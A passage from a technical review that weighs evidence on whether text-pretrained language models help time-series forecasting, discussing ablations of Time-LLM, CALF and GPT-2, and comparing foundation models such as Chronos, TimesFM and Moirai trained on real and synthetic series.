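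Time-LLM also puts a prompt in front of the patches that describes the dataset, states the task and lists statistics of the context, including its minimum, maximum, median, direction of trend and five strongest lags (the delays at which the series most resembles itself). A program calculates the lags, so the language model doesn't have to work out the length of any seasonal cycle itself.

CALF has two branches. One passes word-aligned vectors through a frozen language model. The other passes the series through a copy of that model with trained adapters and makes the forecast. Extra terms in the training loss push the two branches towards similar results.

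### Removing the language model

Tan and colleagues tested three simplified versions of each design. One removed the language model, and the other two replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block (an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer). They trained each version in the same way as the original and compared the two on 13 datasets using two metrics, MAE and MSE. Across the 26 combinations of dataset and metric, at least one simplified version outperformed Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

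These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because each original model had to beat three simplified versions. If all four versions were equally accurate, the original would come first about a quarter of the time, and the simplified versions would win 19.5 of 26 cases. The 19 wins against OneFitsAll are what we'd expect if GPT-2 made no difference. A direct comparison gives the same impression, since deleting GPT-2 lowered the MAE on seven datasets, raised it on five and left it unchanged on one.

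Time-LLM's 26 losses suggest a real disadvantage, but they depend on Tan and colleagues' rerun. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, but their MSE for Time-LLM was higher than the published one on all eight datasets that both teams used. With the published figures, Time-LLM would have a lower MSE than every simplified version on six of the eight. The rerun is the fairer comparison because all the versions went through the same setup, but "26 of 26" probably overstates the gap.

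Even equal accuracy would hardly justify the language model's extra computation. Time-LLM has about 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train on the weather data, while the simplified versions have 0.2 to 0.3 million parameters and took about two minutes.

To isolate the effect of text pretraining, Tan and colleagues ran CALF with pretrained or random weights, and either trained the language model further or left it frozen. Across eight datasets and two metrics, trained random weights gave the best result eight times, frozen pretrained weights five times, and the original CALF (pretrained weights with further training) three times. Frozen random weights were never best, and they did worse than frozen pretrained weights on seven of the eight datasets, though never by more than about 3%, so text pretraining did help a little. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective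 in Time Series Analysis* (2024) similarly reports that Time-LLM and a related design, S2IP, did as well or better with random weights.

The shuffling experiment is less convincing. If the language model tracks the order of events, shuffling the context should raise the full system's error more than the simplified versions' errors. On ETTh1, error rose about as much with the language model as without it. On weekly influenza data, full shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and its simplified versions' errors by 73% to 77%, but CALF showed no such pattern. The test is also hard to interpret because the output layer has separate weights for each position in the series, which makes a forecaster sensitive to order even without a language model.

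Pretraining might matter more when data are scarce, so Tan and colleagues also trained the models on only 10% of each dataset. Time-LLM and its version without a language model performed about equally, with seven wins to six and one tie. A simplified version of CALF did better than the full model in 12 of 14 cases.

Almost all of this evidence comes from training and testing on different parts of the same dataset. It shows that a forecaster trained on data from its target dataset doesn't need a language model. Whether a language model helps with transfer to an unseen dataset is a separate question, and later experiments concentrate on it.

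### Why the source data matter so much

Zhang and colleagues showed that a test within one dataset can be a poor measure of what the network inside a forecaster contributes. They took three frozen networks with GPT-2's architecture: one with its text-trained weights, one with diagonal weight matrices that pass the input through almost unchanged, and one with weights pretrained on a large collection of time series. They then trained new input and output layers for each on small public datasets. All three were about equally accurate, so even pretraining on time series gave no visible advantage. The new layers had adapted to whatever lay between them. Tan and colleagues' finding of no benefit is therefore weak evidence about what a language model could contribute elsewhere.

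Training the outer layers on one small dataset and testing on another does not solve this, because the result depends heavily on the training dataset. Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-2 frozen, trained the outer layers on various datasets and measured the MAE on the hourly ETTh1 data.

| Training data for the outer layers | MAE on ETTh1 |
|---|---|
| ETTh1 itself | 0.402 |
| Hourly electricity use | 0.400 |
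| ETTm1 (the same transformer, every 15 minutes) | 0.506 |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.578 |
| Daily exchange rates | 0.674 |
| About 100 million samples from many domains | 0.465 |

Data from electricity customers were a better training source than data from the same electrical transformer at a different sampling rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the source and target distributions match. For ETTm1, the change of sampling rate is a simpler explanation. Either way, a good score in this kind of test can come from a lucky choice of source, even if GPT-2 contributes the same amount each time. Training the outer layers on a large and varied collection of time series is the remedy.

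### Training on 55 datasets and testing on seven others

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that earlier tests were too small to show language models' strengths. They gathered 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations, used 55 for training and held out seven. GPT-2, with all its layers, received 512 past values in patches of 32 and forecast 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead.

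They compared two ways of connecting a series to a language model:

- **Pre-alignment** changes the series before it enters the language model. As in Time-LLM, an attention layer rewrites the patches as mixtures of word vectors, here after principal component analysis has reduced the vocabulary to its main directions of variation. GPT-2 stays frozen.
- **Post-alignment** feeds the patch vectors straight into GPT-2 along with the prompt and trains GPT-2's own weights on the forecasting task, so that the adjustment happens inside the language model.

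For both pre-alignment and post-alignment, they trained one version with GPT-2's text-trained weights, one with random starting weights and one without GPT-2. The random weights stayed frozen under pre-alignment but were fully trained under post-alignment. The table gives the MSE on the held-out datasets, averaged over the four horizons.

| Dataset | Pre: text | Pre: random | Pre: no GPT-2 | Post: text | Post: random | Post: no GPT-2 |
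|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 | 0.963 | 1.324 | 1.564 |
| Solar power | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.311 |
| Beijing air quality | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| Plant sap flow (CzenLan) | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.337 |
| Plant sap flow (ZafNoo) | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| NASDAQ shares | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 | 0.749 | 0.793 | 1.023 |
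| Road traffic (PEMS) | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.266 | 0.281 |

Text-trained weights gave the lowest error on six of the seven datasets with pre-alignment and five with post-alignment. The pre-aligned model also had a lower MSE than the time-series foundation models Chronos and UniTS on all seven datasets, and than Moirai on five. Those three models date from 2024 and had their own training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of GPT-2. The ablation is much more informative, and its result appears to contradict Tan and colleagues.

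### How strong are the controls?

Under pre-alignment, comparing text-trained weights with random ones is a weak test. A frozen random network scrambles its input, and the surrounding layers have to work with the result. Deleting that network lowered the MAE on all 17 datasets in the study, both familiar and held-out, so beating it shows mainly that GPT-2 is better than a component that makes forecasts worse.

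Deleting GPT-2 is a better control. Compared with the model without GPT-2, the one with text-trained weights had 21% lower MSE on the held-out datasets on average (a geometric mean calculated from the table). The reduction falls to 12% without NASDAQ, which has only 1,244 time steps. At the longest horizon, each test window takes up 1,232 of those steps (a context of 512 and a horizon of 720), so there are at most 13 windows, all covering nearly the same period. The comparison also omits the last-value forecast.

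Deleting the language model is an imperfect control because it removes a large network as well as the text training. Tan and colleagues addressed this by replacing the language model with a small trained attention layer or transformer block, but Qiu and colleagues did not do the same for the pre-aligned model.

The cleanest comparison is under post-alignment, where the text-trained and randomly initialised networks have the same architecture and training. Here the text-trained weights reduced MSE by 6% on average, and by only 2% without the wind data. Each version had only one training run, so differences this small could be chance.

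One result is more favourable to the language model. On all seven held-out datasets, the pre-aligned model with GPT-2's frozen text weights had a lower error than the post-aligned network trained from random weights, by 12% on average, even though that network was the same size and its layers had trained on billions of observations. But the two systems also connect the series to the network differently, and this seems to explain some of the improvement, since the pre-aligned version with GPT-2 deleted also beat the network trained from random weights on three of the seven datasets.

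On familiar datasets the benefits were less consistent. With pre-alignment, deleting GPT-2 gave the lowest MSE on four of ten datasets (ETTh1, ETTm1, road traffic and electricity use). On electricity, the error was 0.158 without GPT-2 and 0.168 with it. Qiu and colleagues found that text-trained weights helped most on series whose distribution drifts over time, and reproduced this result in artificial series. This is plausible because patterns fitted earlier are unreliable if the data keep changing.

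### What did the prompts contribute?

Every series in Qiu and colleagues' study came with a prompt. The prompt for the solar data, for example, describes the dataset as 137 series of solar power production at 10-minute intervals and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the context. None of this reveals future values, but a forecaster could infer from the interval alone that a day lasts 144 steps. The version without a language model presumably couldn't use this information.

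On the held-out datasets, removing the prompts raised the pre-aligned model's average MSE from 0.524 to 0.673. Without GPT-2 it was 0.761, so removing the prompts eliminated about 60% of GPT-2's advantage. For the post-aligned model, removing the prompts raised the average from 0.548 to 0.626, slightly worse than the 0.609 that randomly initialised weights achieved with prompts. These averages give a lot of weight to the wind and NASDAQ data, where errors are largest. A fair test of pretraining would also remove the prompts from the randomly initialised model, but Qiu and colleagues don't report that result.

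Earlier experiments suggested that prompts hardly matter. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025), replacing all prompts at random raised the average MSE on ETTh1 by about 4%, mostly at one horizon, and made almost no difference on ETTh2. Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*, point out that such tests used static prompts and small language models. A description that never changes can't help a forecaster distinguish one series from another, but when training covers 55 datasets, a dataset's description can label the kind of series that follows.

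Using a description of an unfamiliar dataset is a real ability that text pretraining could well improve, but it differs from carrying patterns over from text to numbers. Giving a purely numerical model the sampling interval as an extra input might provide much of the same ability more simply.

### Were the held-out datasets really from new domains?

Qiu and colleagues call all seven held-out datasets "out-of-domain", but at least one is not by the definition used here. They describe the Traffic data, used in training, as hourly road occupancy from highway sensors, and the held-out PEMS data as hourly road occupancy from traffic sensors. The held-out Wind and Beijing air quality data include temperature, pressure and humidity, while the Weather data used in training cover air temperature, humidity and wind. They name only ten of the 55 training datasets, so the other 45 may include closer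 matches.

This weakens the claim of "cross-domain generalization", because the study shows transfer to new datasets, some of them from familiar domains. It doesn't undermine the ablation, since all the versions were trained on the same data and would benefit from the same familiarity.

The prompt's description of PEMS also seems wrong. It refers to 48 months of hourly data, but 17,856 hourly steps would cover only about two years. PEMS is one of the two datasets where text-trained weights did worse under post-alignment, though there is no evidence that the description caused this.

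### Sending patches through the language model or around it

To find out when the language model is useful, Qiu and colleagues added a small trained router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or past it. The router computes a score $z_i$ for each of the two paths, adds random noise $g_i$ during training and picks the higher total. An all-or-nothing choice gives the training procedure no gradient to follow, so gradients flow through a smooth substitute:

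$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((z_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

As training lowers τ from 1 to 0.1, one of the two values approaches 1 and the other approaches 0. When forecasting, the router chooses by score alone.

With pre-alignment, the routing on familiar datasets closely matches the ablation results. The router sent only 14% to 21% of patches through GPT-2 on the four datasets where deleting it worked best, and 59% to 73% on the other six. When random weights replaced the text-trained ones, the share fell on most datasets, and on the held-out ones it dropped from 65–84% to 14–26%.

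This is better described as the same evidence in finer detail, because training rewards the router for choosing whichever path gives the lower error. Qiu and colleagues instead present it as direct evidence of why language models help. On a held-out dataset, the router also applies a rule it learned from other datasets, which can be wrong. The router sent 78% of the ZafNoo patches through GPT-2, even though forecasts for that dataset were better without GPT-2.

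The routing also depended on the text prompts. When the researchers removed them, the average share of held-out patches that went through the pre-aligned GPT-2 fell from 73% to 38%. Much of the routing to GPT-2 may therefore depend on the description of the data rather than on the language model's ability to model sequences.

### Does a stronger language model help?

If forecasts draw on general abilities, they should improve when GPT-2, a 2019 model, is replaced with a much better language model. Qiu and colleagues tried two sizes of Qwen-3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. The table gives the average MSE on the held-out datasets, with prompts.

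| Language model | Pre-alignment | Post-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.541 | 0.525 |
| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.529 | 0.541 |

The Qwen models did not consistently improve on GPT-2. Both did slightly worse with pre-alignment and slightly better with post-alignment, where the smaller Qwen model did best. Both are much smaller than leading models, so a larger model could still help. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gap between text and numerical series may be harder to bridge in larger models.

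They did find that keeping only half of the language model's layers increased the error, and they argue that earlier negative results came partly from using shallow models. That objection does not apply to Time-LLM, which used almost all of Llama-7B's parameters in Tan and colleagues' tests and still lost.

### One architecture, different weights

Zhang and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment, giving every forecaster the same architecture and training data. They used about 100 million samples from several domains, excluding the test datasets, and no text prompts. In one model, they froze GPT-2's text-trained layers and trained only the input and output layers. In another, they kept those outer layers but replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones and trained them on the series. They also trained a third model entirely from scratch and a fourth with frozen diagonal matrices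 that pass the input through almost unchanged.

The table shows the MSE over 96 steps, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a much smaller model that has a single linear layer in place of GPT-2 and was tested on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Frozen GPT-2 | GPT-2 layers retrained on series | Everything trained on series | Diagonal matrices | Small linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
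| ETTh1 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.802 | – |
| ETTh2 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.269 | 0.381 | 0.271 |
| ETTm1 | 0.542 | 0.419 | 0.434 | 0.745 | – |
| ETTm2 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.323 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.508 | 1.508 | 0.708 |
| Electricity | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.198 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Exchange rates | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.553 | 0.205 |

Frozen GPT-2 was far better than the diagonal matrices on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models have some capacity to model time series. But the diagonal matrices are evidently a very weak baseline, much like a frozen random network. The small linear model did slightly better than frozen GPT-2 on three of the five datasets where they tested both, and GPT-2 was clearly better only on traffic and exchange rates.

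The model trained entirely on time series beat frozen GPT-2 on all seven datasets, by 1% to 25%. It stayed ahead when the researchers fine-tuned both models on 10% of each target dataset, which suggests that the outer layers were not the reason GPT-2 did worse.

Text-trained weights were not a better starting point for further training either. When Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2's layers on the series, starting from text-trained weights gave errors within about 3% of those from random weights. Qiu and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap in favour of text-trained weights in their post-aligned models, but those models also used prompts.

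Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much numerical training it would take to match the benefit of text pretraining. They retrained the GPT-2 layers from random weights on increasing amounts of data until the error matched that of frozen GPT-2. This took 15 to 50 million samples, depending on the dataset. The estimate is probably too high, because the retrained layers had to work with outer layers fitted to GPT-2. Text pretraining therefore seems to help forecasting somewhat, but no more than training on a fraction of one public collection of time series.

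The version of *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* published at the data-mining conference KDD (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that the language model "shows some promise" but does not consistently surpass models trained on large collections of time series. The experiments cover only the smallest GPT-2 and one forecast horizon, and they omit the seasonal naive baseline, so they are better for comparing sources of training than for measuring practical accuracy.

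### Does it help to make a series look like words?

The two large experiments gave conflicting results on word alignment. Qiu and colleagues recommend pre-alignment because it had a lower MSE than post-alignment on six of the seven held-out datasets. When Zhang and colleagues added Time-LLM's attention layer, with 1,000 vocabulary items, to their frozen GPT-2, the error rose on all seven of their datasets. It went from 0.476 to 0.782 on ETTh1 and from 0.263 to 0.896 on electricity.

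A plot of the internal vectors shows that the patches were almost entirely separate from GPT-2's word vectors without the extra layer. Adding the layer moved them in among the word vectors, but the forecasts got worse. Resembling word vectors is therefore not enough to improve the forecasts, and forcing patches into that region may discard numerical detail that the output layer needs.

Qiu and colleagues' comparison can't settle whether alignment helps, because pre- and post-alignment differ in two ways. One rewrites the patches as word mixtures and keeps GPT-2 frozen, while the other does neither. Freezing alone might have protected the model from overfitting to its training datasets. Qiu and colleagues also used a different method to compress the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues tested alignment more directly by comparing a frozen GPT-2 with and without it, and their result counts against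 alignment, at least in Time-LLM's form.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues propose a new version in *Markovian Linguistic-Temporal Bridge*. They argue that matching patches to words one at a time gives the language model a string of unconnected tokens, so their method tries to match the structure of the whole sequence. This addresses a real weakness, but the method would need the same controls before anyone could attribute an improvement to language pretraining.

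### What the experiments support together

| | Tan and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly the target dataset | 55 datasets | About 100 million samples |
| Prompts | Time-LLM only | Yes | No |
| Frozen text weights against frozen random or diagonal ones | Slightly better (CALF) | Better | Much better |
| Text weights against random ones, both trained further | Slightly worse (CALF) | 6% lower error on held-out data | About equal |

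All three experiments are compatible with GPT-2's weights containing some structure that is useful for sequences in general. That is a limited form of transfer from text to numbers. It becomes hard to detect once the same network has trained on enough series, as we'd expect if training on text and training on series teach it similar things. None of the experiments shows that the best forecaster needs a language model when its only input is the series.

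It is unclear whether Qiu and colleagues' gains would remain without the prompts. A test would use their 55 datasets and Zhang and colleagues' controls, give every version the sampling interval as a number, and repeat each training run with several random seeds. It should also include a version with a small trained transformer block in place of the language model, and hold out whole domains. If frozen GPT-2 still beat a network trained on the series, there would be a good case that models learn something about sequences from text that they don't learn from numerical data. If the advantage disappeared, the language model would mainly be helping by using a description of the data.

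## How do models trained only on time series transfer without text?

Time-series foundation models are the key comparison for language models that forecast. Most use a transformer, as language models do, but are trained only on numbers. If they transfer to new datasets as well as language models do, zero-shot forecasting does not require text pretraining.

Models trained only on time series transfer at least as well as language models, and usually better. In the GIFT-Eval-CTX tests described earlier, four of these models had lower errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 when every system received only numbers. Some models trained only on synthetic series still beat a seasonal naive forecast comfortably. So a network can learn patterns that carry over between domains without text, and to a large extent without real data.

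### Chronos turns values into tokens

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) built the forecaster *Chronos* by changing a language model as little as possible. Language models work with a finite vocabulary of tokens, but a time series can take any value, so Chronos converts each value into one of a fixed set of tokens. The rest is a standard architecture, usually that of Google's language model T5. The researchers started with random weights and trained the model on time series.

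Chronos first divides every value in the context by *s*, the average absolute value. It then gives each scaled value the number of the bin whose centre $c_j$ is nearest:

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_t| \qquad \tilde{y}_t=\frac{y_t}{s} \qquad \text{token}_t=\arg\min_j\,|\tilde{y}_t-c_j|$$

Suppose the context is 10, 20, 30 and 40, and there are five bins, centred on 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Dividing by the average, 25, gives scaled values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, so the tokens are 2, 3, 3 and 4. If the model draws token 5 next, the forecast is the centre of that bin times the average, or 2 × 25 = 50. As in LLMTime, the model draws one token at a time, and repeating the process 20 times gives a range of possible futures.

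In this example 20 and 30 share a token, so the model cannot distinguish them. The real Chronos uses 4,094 bins spaced evenly from −15 to 15, so neighbouring centres would be only 0.18 units apart here. But fixed bins still fail on some series. If a machine part sells only one unit every 50 days, *s* is 0.02 and the largest value Chronos can forecast is 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, so it can never predict a sale. A wave that moves between 49 and 51 fits into about six bins, so Chronos can represent it only coarsely.

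Chronos represents numbers as tokens, each standing for a bin of values. Its training loss penalizes probability placed on a wrong bin equally whether that bin is next to the right one or far away, so the loss contains no information that token 3 lies between tokens 2 and 4. Chronos still learned to spread its probability over neighbouring bins, which means it picked up the order of the numbers from the data. It also gets no dates or sampling frequency, so it has to find any seasonal cycle in the values.

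Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on 28 time-series datasets with about 84 billion observations, and no text, then tested it on 27 other datasets. It was clearly more accurate than statistical methods fitted to each series, and about as accurate as the best neural networks trained on the target datasets. It also beat LLMTime and GPT4TS, which both use language models trained on text, even though GPT4TS had adapted its model, GPT-2, to each dataset.

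Chronos's general training did not teach it everything useful for forecasting new datasets. Its lead over seasonal naive was smaller on them than on 15 datasets whose earlier values it had trained on, although the new ones may just be harder to forecast. After another 1,000 training steps on each target dataset, the version with 46 million parameters overtook every other method, including much larger versions of Chronos.

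### Starting from text-trained weights

Because Chronos uses T5's architecture, it can start from T5's weights. Ansari and colleagues tried this with four model sizes, from 20 million to 710 million parameters. For each size, they trained four models on time series. One started from weights pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text, and the other three started from random weights.

The models with random starting weights reached a lower training loss. In the two larger sizes, the models with text-trained starting weights reduced their loss faster at first but ended with a higher loss. On both familiar and unseen test datasets, the models with text-trained starting weights performed within the range of the three random ones or slightly worse. Ansari and colleagues concluded that language-model weights are "not particularly remarkable" for forecasting.

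This is one of the cleanest tests of whether language knowledge transfers, because the architecture and data were the same and there were no prompts. However, it used only one text-trained starting point per model size, and all the weights kept changing for 200,000 steps, long enough to overwrite whatever they held at first. The larger models' faster start suggests that the text-trained weights did hold something useful, but that the models soon learned it from the series anyway. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 suggest the same. The result shows that text pretraining adds nothing measurable once a model has trained on enough series, but it doesn't show that a frozen or prompted language model has no forecasting ability.

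### TimesFM and the move to patches

Google's TimesFM works with the values directly instead of sorting them into bins. It handles patches much as an adapted language model does, except that every layer was trained on time series. Patches also make the input much shorter. With 32 values per patch, 512 vectors cover 16,384 time steps, while 512 Chronos tokens cover 512.

Patch models differ in which patches each patch can use. TimesFM is decoder-only, so each patch uses only itself and earlier patches. In Moirai, from Salesforce, each patch can use all the others, and the model forecasts by filling in masked patches for the future period. The first Moirai handled several variables by joining them into one long sequence, so its memory use grew with the square of the number of variables. Moirai-2 forecasts one series at a time and has only 14 million parameters.

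Amazon has also dropped the bins. Its intermediate model, Chronos-Bolt, reads patches and predicts quantiles for 64 steps at a time, as *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) describes. Chronos-2, which Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, introduced, predicts up to 1,024 steps at once. It learns the quantiles from a loss that penalises the two directions of error differently. For quantile level *q*, forecast $\hat{z}$ and outcome *z*, the loss is

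$$q\,\max(z-\hat{z},\,0)+(1-q)\,\max(\hat{z}-z,\,0)$$

At the 90% level, a forecast that is 2 too low has a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and one that is 2 too high has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The average loss is lowest when the forecast is the 90% quantile, the value that the outcome exceeds only one time in ten. Unlike the loss for bins, this loss grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

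Chronos-2 also removes the fixed upper limit. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which hardly changes small numbers but compresses large ones. A value 100 standard deviations above the mean becomes 5.3.

The newest TimesFM is similar in overall design to Chronos-2. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), its announcement, describes a model that forecasts several variables in a single pass. Both models alternate between attention layers that combine information over time within a series and layers that combine information across related series.

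| | Chronos | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 20 to 710 million | 120 million | 330 million |
| Input | One token per value | Patches of 16 values | Patches of 32 values |
| Output | Sampled tokens, one at a time | 21 quantiles for each step | 9 quantiles for each step |
| Longest context | 512 steps | 8,192 steps | 15,360 steps |
| Uses related series | No | Yes | Yes |

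*Foundation or Formula?* reports that TimesFM-3 was trained on more than a trillion time points, including Google search trends up to 2022 and generated series. According to Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the developers left out datasets that overlap with fev-bench.

### Blended and generated series

Public time series are scarce and repetitive compared with text, so developers generate additional series for training. The Chronos paper introduced two methods for doing this that other teams have since adopted.

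TSMixup blends up to three real series from the training datasets by scaling them and averaging them with random weights that add up to 1. A blend might be 60% electricity demand and 40% shop sales. A third of the time it selects only one series, so the originals also appear in the training data.

KernelSynth uses no real data. It draws series from Gaussian processes, the random functions mentioned earlier, in which a kernel κ(*t*, *t′*) determines how closely the values at two times vary together. Under a periodic kernel with a period of 24, values 24 steps apart are perfectly correlated, so every draw repeats daily. A linear kernel produces straight lines. KernelSynth picks several kernels at random and adds or multiplies them:

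$$\tilde{\kappa}=\kappa_{\text{linear}}+\kappa_{\text{periodic}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde{\kappa}=\kappa_{\text{linear}}\times\kappa_{\text{periodic}}$$

The sum gives a daily cycle on top of a trend, and the product gives a cycle whose swings grow over time. Combining other kernels in the same way produces many different shapes from a small set of kernels.

When Ansari and colleagues added the blends to Chronos's training, accuracy stayed about the same on familiar datasets and improved on unseen ones, as we'd expect if variety specifically helps transfer. Adding generated series improved accuracy further, and worked best when they made up about 10% of the training data. Larger shares tended to make the forecasts worse.

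Chronos-2 relies much more heavily on artificial data. Its developers found few real datasets with several informative variables, so every multivariate example in its training is artificial. A program generates separate series and links them, for instance by mixing them with a random matrix or by making one follow another after a delay. These examples make up half of the training tasks. Any skill Chronos-2 has at using one real variable to predict another must therefore have come from artificial relationships.

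In an extended version of *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested the model on river flow in 1,582 German catchments. They scored the forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. Using only past flow, Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.15. With weather data it reached 0.68, although its training included no river-flow records. This is impressive transfer, because the model had to infer from the context how each river responds to rain. A group of specialised neural networks trained on these catchments scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it only after further training on the same data.

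The advantage is smaller where the data have fewer patterns to exploit. On 110 components of German consumer prices, Chronos-2 did about as well as AutoARIMA when it forecast each component separately. It outperformed AutoARIMA only when it forecast related products together.

### Models that have seen no real data

Models trained only on generated series provide some of the best evidence that general temporal structure transfers, because their accuracy can't come from overlap with the test data or from training on similar real records. The table lists five of these models. Its two MASE figures are relative to a seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval and come from *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026).

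| Model | Generated training data | Accuracy on real series |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastPFN | Trends with daily, monthly and yearly cycles | Much worse than Chronos trained on KernelSynth |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | KernelSynth | Worse than with real data, but better than several baselines |
| Wen and colleagues' transformer | KernelSynth | Relative MASE of 0.832 |
| TabPFN-TS | Artificial tables | Relative MASE of 0.771 |
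| Chronos-2, generated data only | Several generators | Slightly worse than with real data on two benchmarks, with a larger gap on fev-bench |

TabPFN-TS is an earlier version of the tabular approach that came sixth on fev-bench. Kong and colleagues describe another model of this type, Mamba4Cast. It replaces the transformer with a state-space model (a network that keeps a running summary of the past) and predicts the whole horizon in one pass.

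Even the weaker of the two GIFT-Eval scores represents an error 17% lower than that of seasonal naive. Ansari and colleagues, in their Chronos-2 results, report a relative MASE of 1.07 for AutoARIMA on the same benchmark. So a network trained only on random mixtures of lines, cycles and smooth curves did considerably better than a standard statistical method. Copying from the context could still explain this result.

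### What the generator's author decides

These results leave open how general the structure is, because whoever designs a generator chooses its patterns. The periods of KernelSynth's periodic kernels match common sampling frequencies, and ForecastPFN's cycles follow the calendar. Human activity also follows the calendar, so the synthetic series reflect some knowledge about the world without containing any real records. A developer who tries several generators and keeps the one with the best benchmark score also lets the benchmark influence the training data, even if that data contains no test values.

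The choice of training patterns has a large effect on accuracy. ForecastPFN and the version of Chronos trained on KernelSynth both learned from artificial series alone, but their accuracy differed greatly. Haugland and colleagues' oscillator experiment, described earlier, turned a forecaster that beat seasonal naive into one that lost to it. Chronos continued a straight line correctly but struggled with exponential growth, and Ansari and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few examples. If they are right, the model has learned many specific shapes rather than a general ability to find the rule behind a series.

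A model that has learned many shapes of series should rarely fail badly, but should lose to a simpler method that assumes exactly the right shape. *Foundation or Formula?* found roughly this when it tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 series generated by nine known processes. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four cycles of history, AutoARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3, helped by being given the season length. But TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. Most of these large errors came from series with only two seasonal cycles, too little history to fit a seasonal model. The other four foundation models in the study were less reliable, so TimesFM-3's reliability isn't a general property of foundation models. TimesFM-3 may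 also have trained on series from similar artificial processes.

### Architecture or data?

New models tend to differ in both architecture and training data, so it is hard to know what caused an improvement. Wen and colleagues used mostly existing methods and data. They trained a plain transformer with patches of 16 values on public real data, TSMixup blends and KernelSynth series.

Its accuracy on GIFT-Eval was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. For instance, its MASE was 1.013 times that of Chronos-2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.987 to 1.041. IBM Research, where several of the researchers work, reported that on its release the model led the benchmark's probabilistic ranking among replicable, non-agentic models without leaked data.

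They then varied the training data and the architecture separately. The scores in the table are relative to seasonal naive. The smaller models have 30 to 37 million parameters and were all trained on the full mixture.

| Model | Training data | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sized transformer | KernelSynth only | 0.832 | 0.584 |
| Full-sized transformer | Real series only | 0.790 | 0.542 |
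| Full-sized transformer | Real, blended and generated | 0.712 | 0.483 |
| Small transformer | Real, blended and generated | 0.731 | 0.509 |
| MLP-Mixer (simple layers, no attention) | Real, blended and generated | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| Mamba-2 (a state-space model) | Real, blended and generated | 0.755 | 0.518 |
| Convolutional network | Real, blended and generated | 0.791 | 0.555 |

Adding blended and generated series to the real ones reduced CRPS by 11% with the same number of training steps. Replacing the small transformer with an MLP-Mixer or Mamba-2 raised CRPS by only 2%. The convolutional network was clearly worse, but when trained on real, blended and generated series together, it had almost the same MASE as a much larger transformer trained on real series alone.

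Hiding eight neighbouring patches at a time during training, instead of scattered single ones, reduced CRPS by 7%, presumably because the model can't fill a long gap by interpolating between its two ends. Extending the context from 2,048 to 8,192 steps reduced CRPS by 4%.

Data and training therefore explain much of what looks like progress in architecture, but perhaps not all of it. Wen and colleagues trained each version only once, and they did not retrain Chronos-2 or TimesFM on their own data, so how those designs would perform with it is unknown. They also introduced the blends and the generated series at the same time, so the effect of each is unclear. FlowState, a state-space model with 9 million parameters, doesn't fit the pattern because it performs well after training on real data alone.

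### Size and variety

Larger models in the same family forecast better, but the gains are modest. Chronos improved steadily as it grew from 20 million to 710 million parameters. Ansari and colleagues found that a 28-million-parameter version of Chronos-2, less than a quarter the size of the full model, came within about one percentage point of the full model's skill score on GIFT-Eval. Wen and colleagues' transformer also improved with every increase in size, and adding layers helped more than widening them.

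Model size is a poor predictor of accuracy across families. Moirai-2, with 14 million parameters, has a relative CRPS of 0.516 on GIFT-Eval, and Toto, with 151 million, has 0.517. Timer-S1, which its developers call "billion-scale", had higher errors than Chronos-2 on TIME, a newer benchmark of 50 datasets.

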